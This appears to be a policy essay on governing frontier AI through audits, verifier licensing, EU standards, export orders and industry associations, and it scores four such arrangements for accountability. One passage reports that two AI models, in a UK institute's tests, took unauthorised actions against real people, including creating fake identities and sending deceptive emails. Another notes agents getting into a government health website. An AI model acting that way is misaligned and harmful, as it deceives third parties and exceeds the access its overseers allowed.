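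Sen. Jerry McNerney called his bill a "first-in-the-nation framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. That may be right, but nothing yet requires the market the framework is meant for to exist.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an AI audit covered by the law without joining a state register. A registered auditor must avoid financial ties that would impair its independence and may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Lawmakers weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the official digest of the final version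 mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

Illinois has its own audit measure, SB 315. Developers should check its final text and effective date before planning around it, partly because Congress may override state audit rules.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The override is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that would make private verification compulsory for the largest developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in early September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

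The verification duty would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. From there the process runs as follows:

1. The verifier examines the developer's safety measures, including those for models used only inside the company. It reports at least every six months, to the developer and the department at the same time.
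2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to give its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate, and the department receives that opinion within 30 days of the original report.
4. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
5. The secretary may then suspend the model for up to 45 days, and after a formal finding for 90 days at a time.

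A catastrophic risk here means a serious prospect that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. Breaking a suspension order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

This design fits the delegation cases closely because the verifier can inspect, criticise and warn, but can't fine anyone or halt a model. The bill is harsher on developers in limiting their access to the courts. A developer can't seek ordinary review of the first 45-day order until the secretary has issued a final one, though it can still ask the department for a hearing or bring a constitutional claim.

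The bill has the same weakness as every audit scheme in which the developer chooses the auditor. It tries to compensate by requiring that reports go directly to the government, and a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their deliberate misconduct caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence.

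The bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. SB 813 might survive because it requires nothing of developers, and AB 1405 might survive because it regulates auditors. A state law that ordered developers to undergo audits would be much more likely to be preempted.

### Codes and standards in the European Union

In *Meroni* (1958), the EU's top court ruled that European officials could delegate clearly defined executive tasks to private bodies if they supervised the work, but could not delegate wide discretion over policy. The officials had let two private bodies in Brussels run a system of levies on companies that used scrap metal. The EU's AI Act stays within this limit by letting outsiders write the details but leaving it to the European Commission to give those details legal effect.

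The first route is the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, at least until formal standards exist, though the Commission may still disagree. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show compliance by other means. The Commission can also formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which would make it harder to describe as voluntary.

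Harmonised standards give private bodies more power. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to turn a legal requirement into technical instructions. If it is satisfied with the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Companies may comply in another way, but they would have to prove that their method meets the requirements, and few will want to pay for that.

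Companies also supply many of the engineers who write standards, which gives them considerable influence over what the law means in practice. But if the standards bodies deliver nothing or something inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself.

The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on the legal status of these privately written standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder and its supplier disagreed about a European standard for crushed stone after pyrite in the stone under a Dublin youth centre's floors caused the building to crack. The court held that it could interpret the standard because harmonised standards form part of EU law. Private engineers had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and given it legal effect by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

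In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies hold copyright in the texts and sell them. The court ruled for the groups because people have an overriding interest in seeing rules that form part of the law. It didn't decide whether anyone can own copyright in such a standard. Under this ruling, a small developer or journalist who asks the Commission for a harmonised AI standard should expect to get it. Outsiders have no comparable right to see a standard that American developers write for themselves.

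### Persuasion and coercion

Officials who have no statute to rely on may ask a private body to act. American officials may criticise a company, urge it to act and call its products dangerous, but they may not threaten official punishment to suppress speech.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from objectionable books, but it had no power to ban a book or fine anyone. It sent distributors lists of titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor, who had received at least 35 of these notices, stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that he had been free to ignore the advice, because people don't lightly disregard an official's "thinly veiled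 threats".

The Supreme Court updated the rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, wanted insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association. According to the association's complaint, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if it cut ties with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Courts consider four factors, none of which is decisive on its own: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

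The ruling matters for associations because Vullo was pressing one private party to hurt another. Sending such pressure through an intermediary doesn't make it lawful. If an official told an AI association that its members' export licences might go more smoothly once they stopped serving a certain advocacy group, the official would be in Vullo's position.

Such cases are hard to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose social media posts had been removed blamed pressure from the White House. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they couldn't show that the platforms, which had their own reasons for removing posts, had acted because of the officials. The National Rifle Association got further, but in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo, the official it had sued, was immune from paying damages because the law hadn't been clear enough at the time.

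Both doctrines protect speech, but a lot of the pressure on AI developers has little to do with speech. For example, an official might push a company to test whether its model can write a computer virus. Courts haven't settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Where it doesn't, a company facing a threat has to argue that the official lacked the legal power to carry it out, or used that power unfairly.

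### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-known use of government power over an AI model in 2026 was an order, so the distinction between persuasion and coercion is of little help in judging it. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it had been ordered to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive. Press reports named the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as its author.

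The order's legal basis is less certain, because the government never published it. Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) infers that it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and took the form of an "is-informed" letter, the kind BIS uses with chip companies. The department had used such letters for years against particular chip buyers, but this order covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States and, as the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Anthropic's own foreign employees.

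The order was arguably lawful. Loveless points out that export controls have always covered software and technology as well as physical goods. American rules have also long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

A court might have found the order too broad. Just Security says the power behind these letters covers activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, but the reported problem with Fable 5 was that researchers could get it to find software flaws by asking it to read some code and fix it. Anthropic said weaker rival models could do the same. Customers also use the model over the internet without receiving a copy, and the department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export.

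No court seems to have ruled on the order. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review, so Anthropic would have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It negotiated instead. Anthropic could have claimed retaliation, since the Department of War had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February and some observers suspected that the government was singling it out, but the order's secrecy made that hard to prove.

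The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to describe the danger in writing, normally give the developer a chance to fix it, notify Congress within three days and publish any final order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. And a flaw like Fable 5's might not meet the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, in which case the secretary couldn't have used the emergency power.

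### When officials ask companies to agree on standards

The order also changed the meaning of later requests. On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating voluntary standards on how developers test and release new models and who gets access to them. Later in the summer, the White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves.

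These requests were probably lawful under the factors in *Vullo*. Nobody has reported an official linking them to a punishment, and safety tests don't target a point of view. Yet TechCentral reported that the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the export order had become "a standing policy tool" that could be used against any inconvenient company. A company lawyer reading a polite request in July would have had that possibility in mind, whatever the official intended.

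Such a request would be much harder to defend if officials explicitly linked it to consequences, such as by hinting that the company's next model will have trouble with export rules unless the company joins. It would also be much harder to defend if it included a demand about opinions. If officials wanted the shared standard to make models avoid criticising the president, for example, even a mild hint of consequences would raise a serious First Amendment problem.

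An official can reduce doubt about whether a request is coercive by making it in writing, stating that refusal won't affect any licence or contract, and keeping licensing staff out of the meetings. The company should keep the written request. If officials force an association to punish a member, or encourage it so strongly that the decision is effectively the government's, a court can treat the punishment as a government act and apply the Constitution to it. In that case, a minister who says the industry acted alone would have to prove it under oath.

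### China's narrower route to court

Chinese law lets people sue an industry association in one situation, when it uses powers given to it by law or regulation. The Supreme People's Court set this out in its 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law, giving the associations for lawyers and accountants as examples. Someone punished by such a body could ask a judge to cancel the decision.

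The same interpretation excludes "administrative guidance", which is official advice that isn't binding, and the statute excludes acts of state in foreign affairs. The December 2024 warnings against American chips were advice from private associations about a dispute between governments. A supplier that lost orders because of them would have had no decision to challenge, even if it could have proved that a ministry wrote the text. Judges also work under Party leadership and can't strike down a law, so a case that reached them would be unlikely to succeed against a policy Beijing cared about.

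In the United States, Anthropic could have challenged its order in court, and the officials who negotiated with it knew that. When CSIA passes on Beijing's wishes, neither side has to plan for a court challenge. The contrast is smaller in practice than in law, because Anthropic didn't go to court either. The most realistic outside check on CSIA's role is a trade complaint by another government, like the one that exposed Japan's informal guidance to its chipmakers in 1988.

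## Making the arrangement answerable to the public

A court reviews an arrangement only after somebody sues, and most of the people a careless AI developer might harm never will. For the public to have any say, officials have to provide for it when they set up the arrangement. They can follow Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires someone with a duty to explain, a forum that can ask questions, and the possibility of consequences.

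### Seven steps

1. Name the public official responsible. A minister or agency head states in writing that the association is acting at the government's request, and answers for it to the legislature. The government gives up deniability, which may be why it wanted an association in the first place. Without this step, the minister sends questioners to the association and the association sends them back.
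2. Publish the mandate and the rules. This takes drafting time, and officials can no longer tell different companies different things. If the rules stay private, outsiders learn about them from leaks. When the White House kept its August 2026 framework for reviewing models private, Nolan reported, even companies working with open weights couldn't tell whether they were allowed to submit one.
3. Seat outsiders with votes. They need pay and technical staff of their own, because a director who relies on the members' engineers will usually end up agreeing with them. Meetings take longer and leaks become more likely. One sign that this step is missing is an advisory board that never appears, like the one the founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) promised in 2023.
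4. Separate funding from findings. Companies pay by a fixed formula and somebody else picks the inspector. They lose the chance to hire an auditor who already knows their systems. Where companies do the hiring, expect auditors who hardly ever fail a client.
5. Publish results and penalties. A member that fears bad publicity may report less or leave, so a voluntary body will find this step the hardest. A body that skips it puts out annual reports full of workshops and papers, with no failures in them.
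6. Allow appeal. A company needs a quick way to challenge a wrong penalty. Outsiders need one too, because no developer will appeal against a decision to pass its own model. Appeals cost money and time, and rivals can abuse them. Without them, a complaint goes back to the people who made the decision.
7. Set an expiry date. Renewal takes staff time, and a company may drag its feet in the final months. Without a date, a stopgap can last for years although nobody has decided to keep it. The 2023 White House commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues, and no federal regulations have replaced them.

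Unusually good evidence supports the fourth step. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants there, published in 2013. For about half the plants, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a common pool, and a second team re-measured some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

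The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The problem is probably worse in AI, because the safety of a model is much harder to measure than smoke, and a second team would have more trouble proving that a favourable report was false.

### How private form keeps the public out

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records. It doesn't cover private associations, so the FMF can ignore a request. The Act does cover an association's reports once the association sends them to an agency, but the agency can often withhold them.

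The leading case on this is *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992). INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspectorate, gave its reports on incidents at power plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC didn't release them without permission. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, asked for copies. The NRC refused under an exemption for confidential commercial information. The reports were about safety, but the courts accepted that they were commercial, because news of safety problems could hurt the utilities' business.

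Under a 1974 test, an agency that wanted to withhold information had to show that releasing it would make such information harder to get in future or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass*, seven of the eleven judges on the federal appeals court in Washington kept that test only for information that companies must hand over. For information that companies supply voluntarily, the majority asked only whether the supplier customarily keeps it from the public. INPO did, so the NRC won. The ruling gives more protection to an association that never publishes its findings than to one that usually does.

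Critical Mass argued that the NRC had the power to demand the reports, and that agencies and companies could now make submissions voluntary to keep them secret. The majority answered that FOIA does not require an agency to collect information in the way that would make the most of it public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented and would have kept the older test.

Since 2019, it has mattered less under the Freedom of Information Act whether a company supplied information voluntarily. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* on a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each store received in food stamps. The Court dropped the requirement that disclosure would cause serious competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the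 same, but left open whether the promise is necessary. An agency can therefore often withhold even reports that it required. A 2016 amendment helps requesters a little by allowing an agency to withhold information under the exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Threat reports shared under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act have their own exemption while that law remains in force.

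A reporter who suspects that officials drafted an association's statement has a much better chance of getting the emails from an agency than from the White House. Agencies may withhold internal deliberations, but in *Klamath* (2001) the Supreme Court ruled that exchanges with outsiders pursuing their own interests aren't internal. An association lobbying for its members would usually be such an outsider. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the president's closest staff, and the public can generally request presidential records only once the president has been out of office for five years.

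The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the government to have a charter, a balanced membership and meetings that are announced in advance and normally open. A committee expires after two years unless the government renews it. But the Act covers only groups that the government sets up or "utilizes", and courts read that word narrowly. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act didn't cover an American Bar Association committee that rated possible federal judges, even though the department regularly asked for its ratings. The Commerce Department would have to follow the Act if it set up its own panel of AI developers, but probably not if it asked the FMF for the same advice.

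An agency can close much of this gap by agreeing with an association, before accepting its reports, which parts it will publish and when. The agency has the most leverage at that point, because if it later promises secrecy, the reports may be exempt from disclosure under *Argus Leader*.

### Legitimate secrecy about security

Some secrecy protects the public, such as withholding working jailbreaks and the questions used in safety tests. INPO's reports drew on frank conversations with plant staff, who might have said less if they had expected their words to be published.

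The argument is harder to judge for the government's own rules. Under the June 2026 order behind the August framework, the benchmarking process for deciding which models the framework covers may be classified, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision, according to Nolan. Officials could reasonably argue that a list of thresholds would show a foreign government which abilities Americans worry about and can measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, argued that a rulebook doesn't work if only the technology companies know its contents. The White House briefed the companies that are best placed to game a threshold by keeping a model just under it.

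Aviation has a reporting system that protects people who report problems and still publishes what they report. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent accounts of near misses to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details and puts reports in a public database. The regulator generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. An AI version with only six companies reporting would also need to delay publication.

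Some details will have to stay secret even after a delay. Officials can keep secret how an attack worked and still disclose that it happened, who dealt with it and under which rule. A few outsiders, such as members of a congressional committee or an agency's inspector general, should still see the secret details so that they can tell the public whether the published summary is fair.

### The case for associations

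A government can get expertise without an association, though expertise is the usual reason for using one. It can hire experts, as the UK AI Security Institute has done by recruiting researchers from leading developers, whose models it tests itself. It can also consult company engineers without giving them a vote, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does with its technical committees.

Voluntary schemes are also quick. The signatories of the White House Accord agreed on dates with officials about nine weeks after signing, while the FRONTIER Act spent the summer in committee. However, companies agree most quickly to things that require little of them. The FMF took about 20 months after its founding to reach an agreement on sharing threat information. Governments can also move fast when they want to. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

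The third advantage is reach across borders, since an association can admit a foreign company without a treaty. In frontier AI this is still mostly a possibility, because all six members of the FMF are American. A statute can also reach foreign companies that sell in the country. Neither method does much to control published weights.

### The case against, and the replies

The most common objection is regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Sacks was criticizing a company for lobbying, but the charge is more serious when developers write the rules themselves. Andrew Ferguson's antitrust objection to a waiver is a version of the same charge.

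Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that California's law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This is a good answer about small companies, but it doesn't address whether a rule might suit Anthropic better than it suits Meta or xAI.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, asks anyone who alleges capture to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately brought this about. A commercial motive alone isn't enough. Defenders of associations can also point out that the classic work on capture was about public regulators, so replacing an association with an agency doesn't remove the danger. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg would avoid a common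 body and leave each company responsible for its own products. This would remove the risk of a common body being captured, but it would also leave no forum for questioning him.

Small and open-model developers worry that they will have to follow rules written by their largest competitors. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the Accord's text calls on "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", not only its signatories, to adopt the four layers of controls. The law firm expects such standards to spread through supply contracts, government purchasing, insurance, and court decisions about what counts as reasonable care. A small developer could therefore lose a contract for not meeting a standard it never agreed to or helped write.

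One common standard is cheaper for a small company than a different questionnaire from every customer, but only if the standard is public and proportionate to the risk. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an audit too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps across the market. She runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in more companies being able to afford one.

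The last objection is that a voluntary scheme gives legislators an excuse to wait. It can also give them a tested draft, as NERC and China's AI Industry Alliance did, though NERC's standards stayed voluntary for almost four decades. A legislator can test an association's intentions by asking it in writing whether it supports a particular bill. If the association cites its own scheme as a reason to vote no, the scheme is delaying the law.

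### What a statute would do instead

Amodei has welcomed the Accord, yet he no longer thinks promises are enough. In his essay of 30 November 2026 he argued that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report. He wants Congress to adopt five rules:

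- Developers assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out compulsory tests.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees.
- A powerful new model waits 60 to 90 days before the developer uses it to improve the next one.
- The government can stop the training or use of a model whose abilities pass certain limits if its safeguards haven't improved to match.

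Under his proposal, federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. People harmed by a model could still sue a developer that had followed all the rules, which would give the public a forum that neither the industry nor the administration controls. Anthropic wants the law to require a waiting period of at least 60 days, but in its own trial it plans to wait only 14, while its rivals don't have to wait at all, so other companies will probably do less.

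Some critics think Amodei's essay doesn't go far enough. He rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked before the essay appeared, is much narrower. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No incident that leading developers have recently disclosed caused damage on that scale, so the judge would normally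 have to rule based on a forecast of harm.

Requiring a judge gives the developer a hearing before it loses sales, which Anthropic didn't get in June. It also slows the government down in an emergency. Charlie Bullock, a researcher on AI law, thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write rules. But he accepts that a weaker draft might make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch, because a president could misuse those powers against a company he disliked. thezvi quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* but is far more hostile, and accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety.

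The draft is also weak on the fourth step. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* notes that AI companies could end up paying the evaluators who judge them. The draft does address the worry about small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the June 2026 framework behind the draft applies only to developers that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

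The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, which is hard to reconcile with the essay. Anthropic had shown it to only a few congressional offices. After the leak, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the company would make clearer that states keep an important role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. thezvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and still finds the bill unacceptable. Cimino made this promise after outsiders had read the draft, which supports publishing such texts early.

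On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that a new public regulator would enforce safety requirements for frontier AI companies operating in the country, with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. The same day, the government released the recommendations of a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website, and it called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

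The regulator would give Australians a named body to question, backed by legal penalties. Most other details are undecided. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists open questions including which companies the law will cover, what "rapidly" means and how large the "significant penalties" will be. The government also has to decide whether to limit the use of incident reports against the companies that submit them. Such limits encourage companies to report but weaken the consequences they face.

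The UK AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent and can't order developers to change or withhold them. Because it is part of a government department, a minister answers for it in Parliament. Anyone can also send the department a freedom of information request, though exemptions probably cover much of what companies supply. The institute publishes results even when they are embarrassing. In August it disclosed that, during its own tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. It explains itself well, but it can't penalise a developer that ignores its findings, and a developer could stop giving it access.

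LaCasse also reports, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the signatories of ten new voluntary pledges, the "Dumfries House Principles", which followed a meeting that King Charles hosted. The Ditchley Foundation, a private non-profit, drafted the principles. If a signatory breaks one, it isn't obvious which minister a member of Parliament should ask.

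### Scoring four arrangements

In the table, 2 means an arrangement meets a step, 1 means it partly does, and 0 means it doesn't. A question mark means there is too little public evidence to tell. The Chinese column covers the China Semiconductor Industry Association's (CSIA) warning of December 2024, on the assumption that the state was behind it.

| Step | FMF | SAFA plan | White House Accord | CSIA acting for the state |
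|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official responsible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Published mandate and rules | 1 | ? | 1 | 1 |
| Outsiders with votes | 0 | ? | 0 | 0 |
| Funding separate from findings | 0 | ? | 1 | ? |
| Published results and penalties | 0 | ? | 0 | 0 |
| Appeal | ? | ? | 0 | 0 |
| Expiry date | 0 | ? | 0 | 0 |

None of the four gets a 2 on any step. Higher scores are possible, since FINRA would get a 2 on five of the steps. It would get a 1 on funding, because its members' fees pay for it, and a 0 on the expiry date, because it has none.

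The FMF gets its only point for publishing its membership criteria and the permitted uses of shared information. Its members fund it and supply its board. It reports no figures on what its members share or fix, and it isn't publicly known whether a rejected applicant can appeal. These low scores do little harm while the FMF mainly exchanges information and writes guidance, but they would matter a good deal if the government asked it to decide which models were safe to release.

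The SAFA column is nearly all question marks because SAFA has no public charter or rulebook. The one firm score is based on a report in The Information that the companies wanted to launch it without government oversight. Several of the people they considered for senior posts come from outside the industry, but nobody has reported who would have a vote. A published charter could resolve most of the question marks.

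The Accord gets one point for its government task force, which meets the signatories and sets dates. It doesn't get a second because the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* makes each company responsible for its own technology and puts no official in charge of the result. The text is public, but the companies' minimum standards may not be. The point for funding is generous. The outside auditor reports to independent directors, which gives it some distance from the executives. But as Desai points out, the Accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could even audit controls it had helped to design.

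Independent directors don't count as outsiders with votes, because they owe their duty to the company. The Accord contains no penalty, though Arnold & Porter thinks a listed company that broke its promise might face action for misleading investors. Companies have nothing to appeal against, members of the public have no way to complain, and the Accord has no end date. The scores for publication could improve after 31 January 2027 if the task force publishes what the companies' board committees find.

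CSIA gets a point because the rules on how the state supervises associations are public, even though any instruction behind the warning is not. Nobody in government took responsibility for the warning, and Chinese courts don't review non-binding advice. Funding gets a question mark because it isn't known who paid for the work behind the warning or whether that affected its content. The column would look very different if it measured accountability to the state, because Beijing can question and punish CSIA much more easily than Washington can the FMF.
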